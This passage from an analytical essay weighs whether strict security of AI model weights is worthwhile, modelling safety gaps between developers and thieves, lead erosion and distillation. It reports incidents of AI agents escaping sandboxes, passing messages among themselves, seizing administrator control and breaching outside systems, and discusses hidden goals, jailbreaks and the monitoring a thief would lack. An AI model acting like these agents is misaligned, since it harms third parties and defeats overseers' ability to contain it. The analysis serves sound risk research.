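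When failures are shared, uncertainty about the thief can also raise the expected *A*. Suppose *t* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, so that the expected gap is zero. The careful thief adds nothing and the careless one adds 0.05, so the expected *A* is 0.025. On the other two counts, only the average value of *t* matters.

### When each count fits

It is natural to assume that the thief's and the developer's failures are independent if catastrophes come mostly from what each organisation does with the model. A thief would choose its own tasks, tools and network access for the model, have its own staff monitor it, and probably train it further. Mistakes by the thief's engineers would then have little to do with mistakes by the developer's. The assumption becomes more plausible the longer the thief works on the model, because its versions will differ more and more from the developer's.

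Shared failures are more likely if the danger is already in the weights. A model might have picked up a goal during training without its developer noticing, and every copy would have it. Copies with the same hidden goal might even cooperate across organisations. Researchers disagree about how much further training would change this. Some expect it to teach a capable model new tasks without changing its underlying goals, so that all copies stay about equally safe or unsafe. Others think a model's safety depends heavily on this later training, which would differ between a company and a spy agency.

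Most cases probably lie between independence and complete overlap. If *q* is the probability that both organisations would fail, then *A* = *t* − *q*. If the failures are independent, *q* equals *dt*, and if they overlap completely, it equals the smaller of *d* and *t*. When both risks are 0.10, so that the thief is exactly as careful as the developer, the security in the example breaks even at *q* = 0.05. It is not worthwhile if the thief would also fail in more than half of the cases in which the developer fails.

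The overlap matters only because the developer is itself dangerous. If *d* were close to zero, the thief's failures could almost never coincide with the developer's, so *A* would be about equal to *t* on both counts. A writer who thinks the developer is very safe can therefore ignore the overlap, but one who thinks every frontier company is taking serious risks has to explain why another organisation with the same weights would fail on different occasions.

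The winner-only count fits best if the first superintelligence lets its owner stop everyone else. Aschenbrenner expects something close to that, so his claim that China would be less careful than the United States matters a lot under this count. The count fits badly if the models are already dangerous during the race, because the eventual loser could cause a catastrophe before anyone wins.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that earlier period. Two firms develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. A rival that merely catches up adds no risk, because only the higher of the two capabilities counts. This matches the result for shared failures with no safety gap. Risk rises only if the rival then pushes the frontier forward or makes the leader do so.

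One theft could pass through all of these situations. In the first weeks, the thief runs an exact copy of the developer's model, so the two would share many failures. After a year of separate development, their failures may be closer to independent. If one side then builds a superintelligence that shuts the other down, only the winner's care matters after that.

### What the model leaves out

The formula covers only one thief, but stolen weights can spread. A state might pass them to an ally or lose them to another state's spies. If *n* thieves end up with copies from one theft and their failures are independent, *A* becomes (1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup>), so enough careful thieves can together be more dangerous than one careless thief. For example, three thieves who are each half as risky as the developer give an *A* of about 0.13 and a *B* of about 0.016, compared with a *B* of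 −0.001 for one such thief.

If failures are shared, only the least careful thief matters, however many there are. Adding a thief with *t* = 0.30 to a group of cautious ones raises *B* from −0.010 to 0.030. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the same problem among developers, where the least cautious one may determine the outcome even if most try to act responsibly. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If the weights were likely to spread, an average of *t* across all the likely thieves would therefore be too low.

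The formula also treats *d*, *t* and *E* as fixed, although each side will respond to what the other does and to what it believes about the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player AGI race in which a "saviour premium" arises when the players differ in their risk of misalignment. A developer that thinks its rival is careless has an extra reason to reach AGI first, and may take more risks to do so. Believing that the safety gap is large could therefore raise *d* and make the real gap smaller.

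Theft might even make *E* negative. In Gan's main example, three racing companies finish the dangerous period of development in 18 months. If every company published its findings about AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk its research added. They would then slow to the pace they would choose jointly, taking 69 months and lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. The worry in *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* rests on the first part of this reasoning, that no company could get ahead if findings were shared.

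However, theft is a poor substitute for open publication because it runs in one direction, it happens late, and the developer may not know about it. Gan notes that even delaying publication restores part of the incentive to race. But if theft still discouraged racing enough to make *E* equal −0.03, *B* for an equally careful thief would fall from 0.008 to −0.004, assuming independent failures.

Fudenberg and Koh's results could support either a positive or a negative *E*. Firms race when the hazard is low, but when it is high they can restrain themselves without any agreement, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. In the high-hazard case, two firms at the same level pause if they are not too far ahead of safety knowledge, but race if they are further ahead. A theft that lets a rival catch up could therefore lead to either a pause or a race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint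 is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, which is worrying because a thief would normally want to hide a stolen model.

The formula also handles badly the case where a blocked thief trains its own model. The term *s* treats this substitute as causing the same kinds of harm as the stolen copy, only less of it. But a separately trained model could have different flaws, so it might fail independently of the developer's model, whereas a copy would share the developer's failures. Suppose the developer and thief each have a risk of 0.10, and the blocked thief trains an equally risky model of its own half the time. The copy would have added no accident risk, but the possible replacement adds 0.045 on average. Extreme security would then slightly increase the risk of accidents, and *B* would be −0.028 instead of −0.010. The effect would be smaller if the thief's own model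 were less capable or came years later.

Finally, the formula gives every catastrophe the same weight. Someone who thinks misuse would kill 100 million people, while a loss of control would kill all eight billion, might divide *M* by about 80. If the thief is as careful as the developer and their failures are independent, *B* would then fall from 0.008 to 0.004. Misuse would hardly matter, and the thief's carelessness would matter more.

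Companies also pay the full cost of security while others share the benefit. Gan's three companies each count only a third of the hazard their own speed adds, and a company deciding how much to spend on security has a similar incentive. With independent failures and no safety gap, the security in the example is worth 0.028 before costs. A company that counted a third of that benefit and paid the whole cost of 0.02 would not buy it, although the world would gain overall.

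Governments may also see losing a race as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat the harm of losing control and the advantage of winning as separate quantities, and allow the harm to be larger. A government using the formula for its own purposes would also have to add a term for national power, which would have the opposite sign for the thief's government.

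## How large the safety gap is

The worked example used invented values for *d* and *t* because nobody has measured either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests. Any estimate of the safety gap therefore rests on indirect evidence, starting with how much of the developer's safety work a thief would copy with the weights.

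### What a thief gets with the weights

A stolen model keeps everything the developer trained into it, including its refusals, its honesty, and any tendency to stop when it meets a restriction. It also keeps any flaws the developer failed to notice.

When thieves take a model's weights, they leave behind the measures its developer built around it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several that apply when the company's own staff and systems use its models, including automated monitoring, sandboxes (isolated computing environments), classifiers that recognise and block dangerous actions, and reviews of code changes.

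| Safety measure | Does a thief get it? | How a thief could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals and honesty | Yes, until further training changes them | Not needed at first |
| Monitoring of what the model does | No | Follow published descriptions, then adjust to its own use |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions | No | Train new ones, perhaps with the stolen model's help |
| Sandboxes and access limits | No | Ordinary security engineering |
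| Records of training and past misbehaviour | Only by stealing them too | Test the model again from the beginning |
| Staff who know the model's habits | No | Recruit them, or learn by using the model |

The behaviour a developer trains into a model may not last long after the model is stolen. An intelligence service that wanted help with hacking would probably remove the model's refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. Thieves who run stolen weights on their own machines can do the same.

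Removing refusals makes misuse easier and could also raise the risk of an accident, because training a model to comply with requests to attack other people's computers might make it less likely to stay within limits in general. A thief would struggle to repair that damage without the developer's training data and methods. A thief who left the refusals in place would avoid the problem, but the model would be less useful for spying.

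How much safety a thief loses by not having the developer's surrounding measures depends on how much those measures reduced the risk. Anthropic's argument that its models pose little risk is partly about the models themselves, which it claims are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. If those claims are true of the original, they are true of an unmodified copy. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, but a thief can't rely on that part of the argument without building safeguards of its own.

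### Why a careful thief may start behind

Suppose a state laboratory that takes loss of control as seriously as any American company has just received a stolen model. Its engineers do not know which tasks have led the model to misbehave, or what the developer did about it. They also have no logs of the model's normal behaviour to help them spot something odd.

Anthropic's response to its own security incidents shows how useful transcripts of past use are. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet when it should not have. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A thief could build the same search tools but would have no transcripts to search until it had used the model for some time.

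Secrecy also makes safety work harder for a thief. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment. A thief could hardly invite outsiders to inspect a stolen model, and it might also limit how many of its own safety researchers knew about the theft.

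However, a thief could learn a good deal about safeguards from published work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. OpenAI's technical report on a serious breakout by its agents includes a plan for tighter network controls, better alerts and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The thief would also have the model's weights, which tools for examining its internal workings require. Chinese researchers already test models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, so a Chinese laboratory could build on their work. A well-staffed state laboratory could probably rebuild the basic safeguards within months, though its staff would take longer to gain the experience to use them well.

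The thief also has some advantages. The developer ran the model first, when nobody knew what it would do, and may since have published warnings about it. An intelligence service has reason to suspect that a foreign company's model contains hidden instructions, and so to keep it well away from important networks. That precaution would also help against a misaligned model.

### How carefully developers run their models

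Even a quite careless thief might not be much worse than a developer that makes serious mistakes. The leading American companies made such mistakes in 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) summarises reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

The most serious known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a highly capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 8 July the agents escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet, where they looked for material to help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke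 into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

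There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of the service. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

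OpenAI also says that the protections on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but a thief would use a stolen model internally, so we should compare the thief with OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI was running one of its most capable models without those protections, as a thief would. A state laboratory that ran the same test on a network with no physical connection to the internet would have been safer.

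Anthropic's record has similar lapses. Its September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during tests built by the same partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company has notified the affected parties, and its wider search of its own transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity.

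A further case came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute was using the model with Anthropic's knowledge, but this is still the nearest public evidence of what happens when a competent government body runs a frontier model it did not train. The institute's set-up was unsafe for this model, and it has since stopped allowing internet access as standard.

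None of these events came close to killing large numbers of people. We know about them largely because the companies and their partners investigated and published their findings. A similar breakout at a Chinese company or an intelligence service might never become public, so we can't compare the two sides by counting incidents. The companies' responses are also evidence of care. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A thief trying to catch up might be less willing to do that.

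In October, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's risk claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

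METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR says its conclusions did not change. The possibility of a veto would give reviewers a reason to be gentle, so their criticisms are easier to trust than their agreement that the risk was low.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the safety gap for a model stolen in July 2026 would probably have been small. Anthropic's safety depended mainly on a limit on what its models could do, and a thief's copy would have had the same limit, so even a careless thief would have found it hard to cause a catastrophe by accident.

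That protection weakens as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report and had discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage. METR had much more access to private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, the developer's safety will depend on its safeguards. The safety gap could then grow, but only if those safeguards work better than the thief's.

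### How Chinese developers score

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey answers that the institute had collected up to 3 June. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the overall score is the average of the six areas. The area most relevant to accidents is "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.

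| Company | Country | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
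| Mistral | France | – | 0.33 | F |

The December figures come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). All three Chinese companies scored lower in July, but the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. Some of the fall may reflect those changes.

The three leading Western companies score clearly higher than the Chinese ones. But xAI is further behind Anthropic (about 2.0 points) than Z.ai is (about 1.8), and two of the three Chinese companies score higher than xAI. On existential safety, the experts failed Meta, xAI and every Chinese company, and gave the leaders no better than a D+. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

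Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tests models directly. Its first quarterly monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers around the world. According to a summary of the results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40 per cent of models scored above 80 for the strength of their safeguards and 20 per cent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. On a test of honesty, which Concordia treats as an early warning of loss-of-control risk, four models scored above 80 and 30 per cent scored below 50. By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the May headline of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

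CAISI has tested Chinese models more narrowly. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks, running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

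In its 2026 assessment of a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found that it appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But the model helped with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI's preliminary results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cover the model's ability to exploit software flaws, so they don't show how carefully anyone would run it.

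China also has official testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, according to the newsletter ChinAI. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that volunteer may not be typical, but the scheme means some Chinese developers do submit to outside tests.

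### What the scores say about a thief

The jailbreak results are the most dramatic of these figures but the least useful for estimating the gap, because they measure behaviour that developers train into their own models. A Chinese laboratory that stole Claude would be running a model with Claude's refusals, so DeepSeek's 95 per cent would no longer matter. At most, the results suggest that DeepSeek gave less priority to preventing misuse. Concordia's findings support that suggestion, since this Beijing organisation and a US government centre both found American models at the top.

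The Future of Life Institute's scores are closer to what we need, but they partly measure disclosure. One of the six areas is information sharing, and several indicators in the other areas depend on what a company has published. A Chinese company with good internal monitoring that it never described would score badly, and only Z.ai among the Chinese companies answered the survey. The institute admits that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

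Even so, some of the difference is probably real. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and a company that had done serious work on loss of control would have reason to tell customers and regulators about it. The experts also gave credit when they found evidence, praising Alibaba for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its Chinese peers and for properly addressing an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

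A larger problem is that the likely thief is an intelligence service, not one of these companies. It might then give the weights to a military laboratory, a national research institute or a favoured company, and public evidence covers only the companies. We can't tell from DeepSeek's score whether a secret laboratory would be much stricter, with isolated networks and vetted staff, or would be under orders to produce results quickly, with nobody willing to report problems.

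The Chinese companies' practice may also reflect how capable their models are. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. A company with weaker models faces less danger of losing control of them, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke out, and a Chinese laboratory might do the same once its models are capable of similar behaviour.

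Theft would disrupt this gradual adjustment. A laboratory that trains each model itself encounters new kinds of misbehaviour one at a time, but a thief would gain eight months of progress at once and might run the stolen model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. The safety gap is therefore likely to be widest just after a theft and to narrow as the thief gains experience. The thief's copy is also most like the original in those early months, so much of the added danger would come from failures that the developer's safeguards would have caught.

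### Would China be less careful?

Ladish and Aschenbrenner both expect that a thief would be less careful, and the evidence on companies' practices supports this better than their own arguments do. All three Chinese companies in the index failed on existential safety. A Chinese laboratory that stole a model would start without the developer's monitors, records or staff. It would probably also be in a hurry, because the developer would soon have a better model. If it had a frontier model but its safeguards were a year behind, *t* could be two or three times *d*.

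Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards thinking the gap is small, since they expect officials in any competing power to accept a large risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support this view. Jurkovic and colleagues also support it, because they judge that limited capabilities did more than safeguards to keep the risk low. A thief would copy a model with the same limited capabilities, and if the developer's safeguards contribute little, a thief without them can't be much less safe.

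None of the writers discussed so far argues outright that China would be the more careful side, but there is some evidence for that view. According to the full report of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires. However, those rules mainly govern services for the public and may not apply to a secret laboratory. Comparing particular companies gives better evidence. If a Chinese agency stole a model from xAI and gave it to Alibaba, the gap would be slightly negative, judging by the 2026 scores.

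A thief could also be safer because of what it does with the model. The probability of catastrophe depends on how many copies an organisation runs and what work it gives them, as well as on how well it supervises each one. A developer that has thousands of copies designing their successors runs a risk that a spy agency avoids if it only uses a few copies to translate intercepted messages. This argument is weak for China, whose main reason to steal a frontier model would be to speed up its own AI research. It is stronger for thieves with fewer chips.

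Warnings about AI from Chinese officials and weakened promises to pause from American companies provide little evidence for either side, because neither shows how a laboratory handles a dangerous model.

The evidence suggests that China would handle a stolen model somewhat less safely than its developer would. Even a careful Chinese laboratory would be handicapped by starting without the developer's records and experience. But the claim that China would skip "all the safety precautions" goes well beyond the evidence.

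### A judgement for each thief

The table gives rough numbers, based on these considerations, for a future model capable of causing a catastrophe. It uses the earlier example's assumption that the developer's risk is 0.10. The figures are judgements, and the ranges are wide because there is little public evidence about most of these thieves.

| Thief | Best guess for *t* | Plausible range | Safety gap at the best guess |
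|---|---|---|---|
| China, state-directed laboratory | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Leading US rival | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0 |
| US rival with weak safety practice | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Russia | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.20 | −0.02 |
| North Korea | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.30 | +0.02 |
| Criminal group | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.30 | 0 |

**China.** The best guess of 0.15 assumes a difficult first few months, then safety practices closer to the developer's. It would be higher if the laboratory used the model for AI research immediately, and lower if the laboratory kept it isolated while staff tested it. In the earlier example, 0.15 is exactly at the break-even point if the two sides' failures are shared, well above it if they are independent, and below it if only the winner's care counts. So evidence about safety practices alone isn't enough to determine whether extreme security against China is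 worthwhile.

**Rival US firms.** There is more evidence about these firms than about any other thief, and it shows that the size of the gap depends on the firm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar scores on existential safety, so the gap would probably be near zero if one stole from another. The index's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its gap would probably be larger than China's. Tests of misuse safeguards divide the companies differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Google's poor result shows that a company can be weak against misuse without being equally weak against accidents.

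**Russia.** There is little public evidence about how Russian laboratories would supervise a frontier model, and they have less experience building one than Chinese or American companies. They would probably supervise each copy less well than the developer does. But Russia has so few chips that it would run the model on a much smaller scale, which may outweigh the poorer supervision. The best guess for the gap is therefore slightly negative, though it could easily be positive if Russia gave the model control over weapons or critical infrastructure.

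Limited scale would reduce the danger from North Korea too, but its likely use of a stolen model is riskier. It would want agents that break into foreign banks and companies, so it would run them on the open internet with their refusals removed. In July, OpenAI's agents went beyond their task even though the people testing them wanted to contain them. North Korean operators would have less reason to rein in an agent that was bringing in money, and might not notice if it started pursuing something else.

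**Criminals.** Criminal groups are likely to be the least careful with each copy. They already use AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Few groups would have monitoring staff or a sandbox. But a single group could run only a few copies and would have little interest in building a more powerful successor, so its total risk of causing an accidental catastrophe may be no higher than the developer's. The risk would be much higher if the group published the weights or sold them widely, because it would then depend on everyone who obtained a copy.

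## Whether theft shortens a lead that would be spent on safety

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can stop to fix a dangerous model and still finish first. If a rival steals the model, the developer may decide that it can no longer afford to stop. This is the lead argument for security, which Situational Awareness sums up as "Every month of lead will matter for safety too". In the formula it appears as *E*, the developer's extra accident risk from having a shorter lead. *E* is the product of three quantities:

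*E* = ℓ · *u* · *v*

Here ℓ is the number of months of lead that a theft removes, *u* is the share of those months that the developer would have used to slow down for safety, and *v* is how much each month of slowing down lowers the chance of catastrophe. None of the three depends on how safely the thief runs the model. But if the developer would have raced anyway, *u* and *E* are both zero.

### How far ahead the United States is

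Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission in April that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. In June the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 is eight months behind. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months.

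The lowest of these figures is for open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes it from a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Benchmark scores can make the gap look smaller still. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, gives a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap in scores is weak evidence of a gap in time unless we know how fast scores are rising, and two models can score almost the same on a test that has become too easy for both. A pseudonymous blog post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, similarly argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not really caught up, even though its benchmark results looked level with those of American models launched one to seven weeks earlier.

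These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. A thief inside an American company might find an unreleased model that is further ahead. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may also have very good models they have not shown, which would make the lead smaller. Eight months is a reasonable figure to work with.

### How much of the lead a theft removes

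Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that China could erase "much or all" of the American lead overnight by stealing weights, copying research secrets or distilling models. Stealing a newer model erases more of the lead. Suppose the lead is eight months, and the thief steals the developer's best model on the day it is finished and needs two months to get it running. The thief is then two months behind instead of eight, so ℓ is six months. If the model was four months old when stolen, ℓ is two months. An eight-month-old model would be no better than what China already had.

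The theft shortens the lead only temporarily unless the stolen model helps the thief build the next one. Stolen weights do not include the training data or methods. A thief that only used the model would fall another month behind every month. After six months, its own research would have caught up with the stolen model, and the lead would be back to eight months.

Theft of a model that can do AI research is more serious, because the thief could use it to build a successor. But the thief would still have fewer chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack suggests that the 3.5-fold advantage might make research 1.9 times faster at equal capability. At that rate, a developer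 that had lost its whole lead would be nearly six months ahead again after a year at full speed. It could instead match the thief's pace and spend the spare computing power on safety. That weakens the lead argument, because a developer could be somewhat cautious even after a theft without falling behind.

But the 1.9 figure may be too optimistic. American companies have had far more computing power than Chinese ones for some time. In one recent year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. If that advantage translated that directly into speed, the gap should have kept widening, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier, partly because followers can learn from the leader.

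### Distillation and open weights as substitutes

A company can distil a stronger model with only a customer's access to it. Anthropic, which wants a crackdown on distillation, says the practice takes much less computing power than training from scratch. It also says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Analysts quoted afterwards in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) did not think distillation was the only reason for China's progress. They also pointed to more efficient use of scarce computing power.

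Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distilling a competitor's model.

A company must be able to use a model to distil it, so distillation can substitute for theft only when the model is already on sale. Lohn contrasts this with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not made generally available in April, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. An open-weight release is a better substitute for groups that cannot train models, because they only need to download it. So *s*, the share of the harm that a substitute would not have caused anyway, should be low for a model that the public can already use and high for an unreleased model well ahead of the rest.

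How much of its lead a developer loses by slowing down also depends on how much its followers rely on it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. A slowdown at the frontier would reduce some of what China gets from the United States. *America First*, a newsletter post, similarly expects slower American progress to slow open models in the rest of the world. If so, a developer that slows down by a month loses less than a month of its lead. Theft would undo part of this advantage, because a thief could learn from a model without waiting for its public release.

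### How long a blocked thief has to wait

The earlier example assumed that *s* was one half. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to calculate it. Commey developed the method to study open-weight release, in particular whether withholding a model delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Applying the method to theft is an adaptation, but both questions depend on how long someone without the model takes to get an adequate substitute.

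Commey treats that waiting time, *T*, as exponentially distributed. This means that the chance of getting a substitute in the next week is always the same for someone who does not yet have one. If λ is the rate per year, then

P(*T* > *t*) = e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, and the average wait is 1/λ years.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 per year and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 per year and wait about 1.43 years.

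Commey's λ covers theft as well as independent development, leaks, distillation and foreign releases. Because *s* depends on what happens when theft fails, we have to take theft out of λ. If the routes to a substitute are independent, their rates add up, so we can subtract the rate for theft. If theft made up 0.30 of the attackers' 0.95, for instance, the remaining rate would be 0.65 and the average wait would rise to about a year and a half.

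Commey shows that releasing a model adds *q*e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> to an actor's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is what the model is worth to that actor. The exponential factor accounts for the chance that the actor would have found a substitute by then. A successful theft helps a thief in the same way. If λ excludes theft, *s* is therefore e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero. Its average over the first year is (1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>)/λ.

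| Average wait for a substitute | *s* after 6 months | *s* after 12 months | Average *s* over the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 7 months | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 9 months | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 14 months | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

If China's average wait equals Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, *s* over the first year is 0.48, almost the same as the earlier guess. But *s* falls over time. Stopping a theft prevents most of the harm the thief would have done in the first few weeks, and very little of what it would have done in the second year.

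The constant rate is the least realistic part of the model when applied to China, because it implies that a laboratory six months into building its own AI model is no closer to finishing than on the first day. If China always took exactly seven months, *s* would be 1 for those months and zero afterwards, averaging 0.58 over the first year. Commey also assumes that different actors get substitutes independently, but a single open-weight release would supply everyone on the same day.

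### Running costs and automated research

Even a thief with no substitute for the weights may gain little from them if the model is expensive to run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord imagines that the computing power used for training levels off at about GPT-4's, while that used for each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year. A thief that used the model as widely as companies use their leading models would pay far more to run it than the developer paid to train it. With a fixed supply of chips, the thief could run only a hundredth as many copies as it could if the computing power needed for each task had not grown.

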